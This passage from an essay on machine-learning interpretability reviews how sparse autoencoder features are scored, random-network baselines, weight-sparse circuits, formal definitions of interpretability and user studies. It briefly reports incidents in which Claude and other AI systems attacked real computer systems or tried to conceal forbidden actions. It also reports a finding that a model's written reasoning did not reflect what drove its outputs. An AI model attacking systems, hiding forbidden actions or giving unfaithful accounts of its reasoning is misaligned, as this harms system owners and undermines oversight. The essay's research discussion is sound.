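The label gets 8 out of 10, or 0.8, while tossing a coin would average 0.5. But the label "the word 'loan'" would get all ten right, so the best explanation of this feature doesn't involve understanding money. The score also depends on which inactive snippets are chosen. If the last four were about credit cards and overdrafts, "borrowing money" would get only 4 out of 10, although the feature and its label would be the same.

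Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 features from each autoencoder like this, with 50 active snippets and 50 random inactive ones per feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe two other versions. In "fuzzing", the model sees snippets with certain words marked and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. In "simulation", it predicts how strongly the feature will activate, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. A simulation of the invented feature that predicted 1 wherever "loan" appears and 0 elsewhere would get a correlation of 0.92. The correlation is below 1 because the simulation doesn't capture that loan sharks activate the feature less than banks do.

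### What a good label leaves open

All three versions test when a feature is active, but none tests what the network does with it. A feature can track a property of the input perfectly even if removing the feature would not change the network's behavior.

Researchers test a feature's role by changing its activity and observing the output, which is called steering. Some well-labelled features fail this test. A note in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* proposes using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will steer a model, which would be unnecessary if a good label were enough. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which prompting and further training, neither of which needs internal features, often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

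Labels also don't show how much of the model's behaviour the features cover. A common check replaces a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. If the model's error rises from 3.0 to 3.2, and would rise to 10.0 with the activity set to zero, the autoencoder has "recovered" 97% of the loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected that small increases in error at this level can still mean a much worse model. By Bushnaq's estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into one layer usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a whole computation requires autoencoders in several layers, which could degrade the model further.

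Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, largely agreed and said that comparing with zeros gives misleadingly large numbers. Gao proposed also asking whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a feature to be active. For the invented feature, borrowing money isn't necessary, because the footballer's loan activates it without any money being borrowed, and it isn't sufficient, because the mortgage doesn't activate it. The presence of the word "loan" is both necessary and sufficient, at least for these ten snippets.

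### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues applied the principle behind the scrambling test for heat maps to internal features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia transformer language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters. They then scored the labels of 100 features from each autoencoder.

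For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. This agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues, who could use label scores to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. So the scores are least informative about the larger models, which people most want to understand.

Random networks do so well because a given word still starts out as the same list of numbers every time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. In another version, Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving each word fresh random numbers at every occurrence. The label scores then fell close to chance, even though all the later layers had their trained parameters.

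The published examples of features from random networks fit this explanation. One feature was most active on "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model that wrote the labels described it as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", but "the letters S-t-a-r-k" describes it far better. Another feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant sports coaches, medical simulators or shoes.

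One could reply that these features are real, much as Yona and Greenfeld replied that a random network may really respond to the only object in a picture. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network may carry out a simple computation by preserving the identity of each word, and that the autoencoder may describe that computation correctly. In that case, a high label score shows that some simple property of the text is present in the network's activity, but not that training put anything there.

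Heap and colleagues did find a difference that doesn't show in the average scores. In the trained network, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. Only the trained network had features that were active on many tokens and still matched their labels well. They therefore don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract features are.

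### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. They first tested whether autoencoders can recover concepts that are known in advance. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They counted a direction as recovered if some internal feature pointed nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated).

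When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation in the data, but one of those three recovered just 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active features for each data point, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variation. The fourth type recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common ones. The invented data are simpler than real activity because the directions occur independently, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only make the task harder.

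Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so for Gemma 2 they compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. The first had random decoder directions that training couldn't change. The second also started from random decoder directions, but training could change them only if each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The third had random, fixed encoder weights.

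| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | Near-random directions 0.79, random encoder 0.60, random directions 0.58 |
| Predictions from labels | 0.90 | Near-random directions 0.88 |
| Recognising a topic from one feature | 0.70 | Random directions 0.70, random encoder 0.65 |
| Changing one fact and no others | 0.72 to 0.74 | Near-random directions up to 0.78, random encoder 0.63, random directions 0.57 to 0.62 |

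(The rows use different types of autoencoder and different limits on active features, so only scores in the same row are comparable.)

The topic test picks the single feature that best separates, for example, positive reviews from negative ones. Guessing scores 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any topic by chance. The last test comes closer to testing a feature's role. It transfers some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

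Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. This follows for the label score, which was only 0.02 lower with near-random directions. But training could still shape the near-random version considerably. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows training to supply 36% of each direction's squared length, and the encoder could learn freely. The versions with a fully random part did clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts. The version with a random encoder also had a lower label score. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so their average can't have been much above 0.79, compared with 0.90 after full training. The results count against citing a high score as proof, but they don't show that trained autoencoders are no better than random ones. The researchers themselves call their findings a critique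 of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders.

### The neurons may be readable after all

A simpler comparison is with the network's own units. If these are about as easy to label as autoencoder features, there is less reason to train an autoencoder. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that units already in a transformer come close to matching autoencoder features in interpretability.

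Cammarata argues that the field was wrong about superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image network, were readable, but 99% to 100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

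The rise from 1.7% to 90% can't all be progress, because the standard changed as well. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as "one thing". For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as reasonable growth from a single job, but a stricter judge might count two jobs. Without an agreed rule for such cases, the 90% figure depends partly on who is judging. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and its figures for language models come from small samples.

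It also illustrates why labels need to cover a unit's effects. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated functions. Often it was predicting that the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. They chose the neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results are better evidence of a neuron's role than a label score, but a neuron can be useful for detecting harmful text without anyone understanding the rest of the network.

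According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a second Goodfire post reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its error by only 2.9%. If so, people would have fewer active units to explain for each piece of text. But Bushnaq's objection applies here too, since a small percentage increase in error can be equivalent to losing a great deal of training.

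### Circuit size as a measure

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, quantify their claim in a way that doesn't depend on labels. They train a network to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangling a finished one. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models, so each neuron has only a few connections.

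They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of parts that can do the task well enough on its own:

1. Choose a set of neurons and other small units to keep.
2. Freeze every other unit at its average activity.
3. Check whether the error on the task is still at or below a fixed limit, normally 0.15.
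4. Adjust the set to make it as small as possible within that limit.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also found that removing only the circuit's units badly damaged performance on the task.

One of these circuits closes a string of text with the matching quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and a single diagram can show it in full.

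A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, which dilute the average and hide the nesting, and when a comment contains stray brackets, which raise the average. Gao and colleagues tested both cases, and the complete model made mistakes in both. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting failures that nobody had seen is strong evidence for an explanation, and label scores don't provide this kind of evidence.

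Circuit size measures how few parts are enough for a task, not whether people understand those parts. Anyone with the model can check it. The lending rule from earlier sections, written as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), needs three connections, two into the inner unit and one out. The stricter rule, which requires both a high income and a guarantor, can be written as max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and also needs three, even though the two lenders make different decisions. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. To go beyond it, they chose the three circuits that looked simplest and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each.

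The measure also covers only the chosen tasks. Only some units in the quotation-mark circuit have the same meaning throughout the training data. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. For the bracket task, the corresponding components have 283 connections, and other parts left out of the simplified account add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

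*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea from tasks to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in an ordinary model. It also calls the zero weights "trivially interpretable". This is true, but it makes the interpretable share of all weights a poor measure, because a model in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero would count as 99.9% interpretable before anyone had explained a non-zero weight.

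Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers have begun to link a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that a change to the first produces a matching change in the second. In one trial, switching the sparse model's signal from double to single quotation marks made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

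### How the laboratories judge these methods now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after they did poorly in practical use. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the team's report of these negative results, and the report's title includes the decision. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described the team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

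Anthropic has kept using autoencoders. The June issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant. The company's researchers have also been improving the Jacobian lens, a technique that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. According to the October issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026), the improved lens more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. This claim is about a feature's role in the model, which a score for the feature's label does not measure.

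The company's interpretability team has also changed its goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the past year had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions.

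Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs, and they don't include a finding that the components were uninterpretable. A method can suit safety work without covering the whole model. To find out whether a model was concealing an action, an investigator needs a reliable signal of concealment and can leave most of the other features unlabelled. But the signal has to be right about what the model was doing, and a label that only predicts which texts activate a feature can't guarantee that.

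## Attempts to state one formal property

The proofs that connect LIME, SHAP and gradients cover only feature attribution, and Räz found no useful mathematical property common to linear models and decision trees. Other researchers have looked for something the families share. One group points to the operations that many techniques use, another to whether a particular user can predict the model, and a third to how much computation it takes to answer questions about a prediction.

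### The same operations for inputs, data and components

Attribution methods can score training data and parts of the model as well as input features. A lender might ask which past loans in the training data, or which neurons, led the model to approve today's applicant. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) treat all three as one problem, scoring each feature, training record or component (a neuron, a layer or a larger piece of the network) for its part in a given output. They argue that the methods for all three use the same operations, namely perturbation, gradients and linear approximation.

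| Operation | Input features | Training records | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion covers part of a photograph with a grey square | Leave-one-out trains the model again without one record | Causal tracing disturbs the network's activity, then restores one component |
| Gradients | The plain gradient shows how the output reacts to each pixel | GradDot compares the gradients of the error on an old record and on the new case | Attribution patching estimates from gradients what restoring a component would do |
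| Linear approximation | LIME fits a linear model to copies with parts switched off | Datamodels fit one to the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the records | COAR fits one to the effects of removing components |

The Shapley value also has a version for each column: SHAP for features, Data Shapley for records and Neuron Shapley for neurons.

The lending puzzle also arises for training data. Suppose a model approves an applicant because it learned from two old loans like hers, either of which would have been enough. If r1 and r2 are each 1 when the corresponding record is in the training data and 0 when it is not, the decision is min(1, r1 + r2), the same as the lending rule. Leave-one-out gives each record 0, and Data Shapley gives each 1/2. Two neurons that can each produce the approval alone would get the same numbers.

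This is a good reason to study the three kinds of attribution together, since someone who knows why removal misleads in one column can expect the same trouble in the others. Zhang and colleagues also find that all three share difficulties with the amount of computation needed, with results that vary between runs, and with evaluation. They use the gaps in their own, longer table to suggest new methods. For example, the table lists methods that use second derivatives for features and for training data, but none for components.

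The computation required can still differ enormously. A researcher can remove ten thousand pixels one at a time by running the same model ten thousand times, whereas a lender who removes ten thousand loans one at a time has to train ten thousand models.

Zhang and colleagues concede that some attribution methods don't fit their categories, including nonlinear surrogates and methods based on sparse autoencoders. They reply that the categories capture most representative methods, which seems fair for attribution. But many techniques in the earlier sections aren't attribution. Rule lists and small linear models need no separate method to score their parts, and a t-SNE map has no output to divide up. Feature visualisation uses gradients, but it produces a picture instead of scores.

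Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes distinguishing kinds of interpretability by the part of machine learning we want to explain and the part we use to explain it. On that scheme, the part to be explained in the unified account is always the model's output, and only the part used to explain it varies.

The operations are also used outside interpretability. Training a neural network relies on gradients, and a mechanic who unplugs one part of an engine at a time is using perturbation. So they explain why certain methods are similar, but they can't be what makes a method interpretable.

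### Predicting what the model will do

A property that concerns the user looks more promising. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* passes on an informal definition, the degree to which a person "can consistently predict the model's result". Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this idea into an equation:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

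Here m is the model, h is the user's own way of reaching an answer, and τ translates the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The left side is the model's output, translated for the user. The right side is the answer the user works out from the translated input. If the two sides are always equal, the model is interpretable to that user. The paper calls this equality inference equivariance.

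For the lending rule, let τ turn x1 = 1 into "high income", x2 = 1 into "has a guarantor" and f = 1 into "approve". Two loan officers have different ideas of how the model works:

| x1, x2 | Model's decision, translated | Officer A: "either one is enough" | Officer B: "only income counts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1, 0 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 0, 1 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
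| 1, 1 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The model is interpretable to Officer A. Officer B gets the third row wrong, so the model is only partly interpretable to B. The 2025 paper allows this because it treats interpretability as a matter of degree.

This is the sort of definition Lipton asked for. It specifies a user, and a single row can refute the claim that the user fully understands the model. But a third officer, C, can meet the definition while misunderstanding the features. C has mixed up the columns and thinks that x1 records the guarantor and x2 the income. Because the rule treats the two features alike, C still predicts all four decisions correctly. Yet C would tell an applicant with a high income and no guarantor that she got the loan because she had a guarantor.

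The definition also excludes no function until somebody decides which versions of h a real user could have. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some h will always satisfy the equation. For example, h could be an exact copy of an enormous network, even though no person could hold that copy in their head.

Checking every row soon becomes impossible as well. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. Checking them all at a billion per second would take roughly 40 trillion years.

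Someone who can see inside the model can sometimes avoid checking every input. Two linear functions of a hundred yes-or-no features agree on all 2^100 inputs if their hundred weights and their constants match, which takes 101 comparisons to check. Another option is to test a random sample. If an officer correctly predicts the model's decisions on 300 randomly drawn applications, we can be 95% confident that the officer's error rate on applications of that kind is below about 1%. The definition requires correct predictions on every input, which a sample can't guarantee, but this may be enough for a bank.

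### The four symmetries

In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) conclude that a user's ability to predict the output is "essential (but not enough)". They add three conditions and call all four symmetries, a word that mathematicians and physicists use for what stays the same when something else changes.

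- **Inference equivariance.** The user can predict the model's output, as above.
- **Information invariance.** The model reduces its input to a few quantities that keep everything relevant to the output. Suppose the lender's form has thirty yes-or-no questions, but only income and the guarantor affect the decision. The full table has over a billion rows, and the user needs to check four.
- **Concept-closure invariance.** The user and the model apply each term to the same cases. Translating "black" as "noir" passes, because both words pick out the same objects, but translating it as "un" does not. This condition catches Officer C.
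- **Structural invariance.** The model combines those quantities in a way that this user can reason about. Imagine a lender who approves applicants with exactly one of the two features. An officer who thinks in points can't reproduce this rule, because if either feature lifts the score over the line, both together lift it further. An officer who can also think "but subtract something if both are present" has no difficulty.

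The extra conditions are needed because someone can predict correctly while misunderstanding what the quantities mean, as Officer C does. Predicting every tested case correctly is also weak evidence about untested cases unless the user knows what kind of function the model is.

Prediction is less clearly essential. The doctors who noticed the asthma effect in the pneumonia model learned something important about it without needing to predict any patient's score. Lipton would call that model decomposable, whether or not anyone could simulate it. Requiring prediction settles by definition a question that Lipton left open.

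### Why the symmetries exclude feature attribution

Barbiero and colleagues disqualify traditional feature attribution, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, because it works with the original input and doesn't guarantee a smaller set of quantities that captures all and only the relevant information. An attribution for a 100-pixel image may contain 100 numbers, and those for one image don't reduce the 2^100 rows a user would have to check.

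That complaint is reasonable for images, but it doesn't apply to the lending rule, which has only two features. Attribution still fails there, for a simpler reason. Two rules can give an applicant the same Shapley values and still differ on what happens if the guarantor withdraws, as the earlier comparison with a stricter lender showed. The values therefore don't give an officer what the first condition on the list requires, however small the input is.

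One could object that the symmetries are conditions on models, and SHAP isn't a model. It divides credit for one prediction among the input features, which may be useful even if it doesn't let anyone predict the next one. Disqualifying SHAP is a fair response to the claim that adding it makes a model interpretable, but it has little force against the narrower claim that the credit adds up.

The definition also excludes decision trees and additive models if their inputs are single pixels, because people don't reason with single pixels as concepts. Sparse autoencoders fail the structural condition because the network can combine their internal features in arbitrary ways. The definition excludes unconstrained neural networks in fields where a higher risk factor must never lower the score.

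A concept bottleneck model passes most easily, because it first predicts concepts that people have labelled and then computes its answer from those alone. A lender's version might read a scanned application, decide whether it shows a high income and a guarantor, and apply the four-row rule. Even this model can fail if a second neural network replaces the rule.

### Who supplies the user's mental model

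Three of the four symmetries refer to a particular person, and the structural condition requires a description of how that person thinks. Barbiero and colleagues represent this description by properties such as linearity or sparsity, which they "assumed to be given". They don't say how to find out which properties describe a real loan officer's thinking.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what people can reason about. If we assume they can reason about linear functions of familiar quantities, the eight-feature apartment model from Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments counts as interpretable, although seeing its weights made people worse at guessing its predictions. The assumption was wrong about those people, and only an experiment could have shown that.

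The group's next paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), makes the dependence on the user explicit. It starts from a user who has a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and derives three symmetries instead of four. The model must agree with the user about what each concept means, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in a way that the user can follow. Predicting the output is no longer a separate condition. The paper adds that different premises would give different theories, much as different postulates give different geometries, so it offers a method for writing definitions rather than one property that all interpretable techniques share.

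This version is so strict that, in their comparison, linear regression, decision trees, additive models, LIME, SHAP, sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse transformers fail all three conditions. The transparent models fail because nothing in a linear model or a tree ensures that its inputs are human concepts. That is only an assumption, which the lending rule satisfies because an officer understands "high income" and "guarantor". A cross in the comparison therefore means that the method doesn't guarantee the property, though a particular linear model may still have it.

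When conditions are stated this precisely, people can measure how far a model departs from them. Barbiero and colleagues tested whether a language model's predictions depend on its written chain of thought. They checked whether the small changes that affect the prediction also affect the explanation, and scored the result from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (no dependence). Qwen2.5 consistently scored above 0.8, so its explanations had little connection with what determined its next word.

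They ran a similar test on Steerling-8B, a language model built on roughly 33,000 concepts with supervised labels and many without. Its predictions depended almost entirely on the 500 or so most active labelled concepts. That is a much better result, but the researchers acknowledge that 500 are too many for a person to work with. When they kept only 16, the model's predictions got worse.

They also conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their own experiment with small language models gives a reason to doubt this. A model that used only concepts had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a second path that carries whatever the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. But the output then depends on more than the concepts, which violates the second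 of their three conditions. Switching off the residual returned perplexity to about the level of the concepts-only model.

Switching off the residual leaves a readable model, which is useful, for instance, for seeing how much of an answer the concepts account for. But this doesn't show that one model can be both fully accurate and fully interpretable by their definition, since the model needs the residual for its accuracy and has to drop it to be interpretable.

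### Ranking models by the cost of an answer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define interpretability without describing the user. They ask whether computational complexity supports common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. By their definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question falls into an easier complexity class for the first than for the second.

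They consider models whose features and outputs are all yes or no. They compare decision trees (and a more general kind of diagram whose branches can rejoin), linear classifiers (which add up points and compare the total with a threshold), and neural networks. The second column of the table below gives the answer to each question for the lending rule, and the other columns give the question's complexity for each class of model.

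| Question | Lending rule | Trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | For an applicant with both, only if k is 2 | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are some k or fewer features enough to guarantee the decision? | For the same applicant, one is | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set of features enough? | "Guarantor" is | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
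| How many of the possible applicants with these known features does the model approve? | With a low income, 1 of 2 | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution, such as a changed application that the model approves, in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial method for one would solve them all. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer, such as an applicant who shares the chosen features but gets a different decision. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one.

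None of these labels means a problem takes exponential time. If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, no method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. But some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential, and many individual cases are easy.

Neural networks are harder than trees on every question and harder than linear classifiers on all but the last, where the two tie. This agrees with the common belief. Whether trees or linear classifiers are easier depends on the question. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision is easier with linear classifiers, but counting approvals is easier with trees.

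A small points system shows why. Suppose four features earn 5, 3, 2 and 1 points, the lender approves at 6, and an applicant has all four. Sorting the features by points and keeping the largest until they total at least 6 gives the smallest guarantee, which here is 5 and 3. The same ordering gives the smallest change that would lead to a refusal, which is losing those two features. But sorting doesn't give the number of possible applicants who would be approved, which is eight out of 16. With many features and long, precise weights, no known method counts them exactly in polynomial time.

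One can count a tree's approvals by starting at the ends of the branches and adding them up on the way back to the first question. But finding the smallest guarantee is hard, because a tree has no single order of importance to sort by. Izza and colleagues' quick procedure for shortening paths through trees doesn't contradict this, because the minimal guarantee it finds isn't necessarily the smallest one.

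The disadvantage of linear classifiers comes partly from how the weights are written. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting takes polynomial time if the weights are small whole numbers, as in many points systems, and that one can always approximate the count efficiently. Neither result holds for neural networks under the usual assumptions. So a clinic that uses a ten-point risk score instead of a tree is at no disadvantage on this question.

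They also compare shallow networks with deep ones. Ordinary complexity classes can't separate the two, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. A finer theory separates them by measuring how difficulty depends on a second quantity, such as the number of changes allowed. If the precision of the weights is restricted and a standard but unproved kind of assumption holds, finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

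### What computing cost leaves out

These rankings cover three classes of models and a few kinds of post-hoc explanation. They don't apply to heat maps, pictures of units or maps of data, and they concern single decisions rather than what a model has learned overall. Barceló and colleagues suggest extending the framework to questions about whole models.

A more serious problem is that complexity theory measures how long a computer takes, relative to the size of the model. If a lookup table lists the decision for every possible applicant, a computer can answer all four questions in time polynomial in the size of the table, so lookup tables do at least as well as trees and linear classifiers on each question. But with thirty features the table has over a billion entries, and nobody could learn much by reading it. A tree with a million branches also does well on this measure because the time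 is judged relative to its size.

The rankings also describe the worst case in a class. Neural networks as a class are hard to question, but anyone can answer all four questions in a minute about the tiny network that computes the lending rule. So a lender who knows only that a model is a neural network can't tell whether it will be hard to question.

Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and a common but subjective belief, and don't claim to have found the right notion. They say that a sturdier definition could not depend on the choice of questions. Their results are still useful to someone who has already chosen a question. If a bank must tell every refused applicant the smallest change that would lead to approval, it can do so reliably with a decision tree or a linear classifier, but may struggle with a large neural network.

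Later work has mostly kept to such specific questions. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when explanations can be computed efficiently for models that combine several others, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) does the same for additive models. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) and *Hard to Explain* (2024) change what counts as an explanation. *Hard to Explain* does this by considering only inputs that resemble the data. Without that restriction, a strict guarantee has to hold for every combination of features, including impossible ones such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

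### Murphy's prediction

Murphy (2023) writes in *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be", a sentence that Barbiero and colleagues quote. People who hold this view usually argue that interpretability depends on the user and the task.

The three proposals give some support to the first half of that sentence, because none of them reaches all the techniques:

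| Technique | Uses the shared operations to attribute an output | Meets the symmetries | Has a place in the cost rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models and decision trees | – | Only if the inputs are the user's concepts and the user can follow the model | Yes |
| Feature attribution, including heat maps | Yes | No | – |
| Synthesised images of what excites a unit | – | No | – |
| Two-dimensional maps of data | – | – | – |
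| Sparse autoencoders | – | No | – |

The second half is a prediction, and three incomplete proposals can't establish it. Barbiero and colleagues reply that a definition can mention the user and still be universal, as three of their four symmetries do. They are right that dependence on a user doesn't rule out a mathematical definition. Whether a key fits depends on the lock, for example, but one can still define fitting exactly.

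But the definition of a fitting key works because anyone can measure the lock. The symmetries leave the user's way of thinking unspecified, so the same model can count as interpretable or not depending on how someone specifies it. The 2025 paper by Barbiero and colleagues describes its own definition as "not universal". Murphy could accept a general formula with this gap and still deny that it can be used to identify interpretable models without further evidence.

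Philosophers have also tried to find one optimal account of explanation. In the talk *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Kim (2021) lists several attempts since the 1940s, followed by pragmatic theories that include context. Kim doubts that anyone will find a single best model of explanation "without context". This claim is weaker than Murphy's because it allows for a definition that includes context. Anyone applying such a definition to a loan officer would still have to find out what the officer is trying to do and what the officer can work out from the model.

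## Usefulness to people as the shared property

A definition that includes the user leads to a simpler proposal, that interpretability techniques are all useful to people. A rule list, a heat map and a labelled internal feature share no calculation, but each should help somebody understand a model or do something with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim found in 2017 that researchers already reasoned this way, taking a system to be interpretable in some way if it was useful in an application.

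The proposal could mean that a technique improves someone's understanding or that it improves what they do, and either can happen without the other. A physicist may understand a model better and do nothing differently, while a loan officer may make better decisions because of an on-screen warning that explains nothing about the model. On either reading, it takes experiments to find out whether a technique has the property.

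### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one. The lending examples are invented.

| Level | Who does what | Lending example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do the real task, or part of it | Loan officers look for wrong decisions in real applications | The technique helps with this task |
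| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, do a simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's decisions | People can use this kind of explanation in a certain way |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and a formula stands in for people | A program counts the questions in a decision tree | The technique scores well on the formula |

A test with experts gives the strongest evidence because it measures whether the technique serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the technique with explanations written by people, because those explanations may help just as much. But such tests are expensive, and a good result with loan officers is weak evidence that the technique will help doctors.

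Simplified tasks cost less and suit more general claims, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The first task measures only what people prefer, while the other two have right answers.

A formula supports a claim about people only if earlier experiments have shown that it tracks something people can do. Without such experiments, a researcher who shrinks a decision tree from twenty questions to ten has shown only that the tree is smaller. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept formulas when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

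*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of explanations with cardiologists, applies these levels to medicine. It observes that many studies rely on lay participants or oversimplified tasks, often because experts' time is expensive. It recommends interviewing the experts, arguing that a measure of an explanation's quality should be partly subjective. Interviews are a good way to learn what cardiologists want from an explanation, but they can't establish that the explanation improves a diagnosis.

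### Choosing the more accurate of two models

Researchers often use simplicity as their formula for interpretability. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested this assumption with 796 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They trained one model of Airbnb prices on New York listings and another on Los Angeles listings. They tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model was less accurate.

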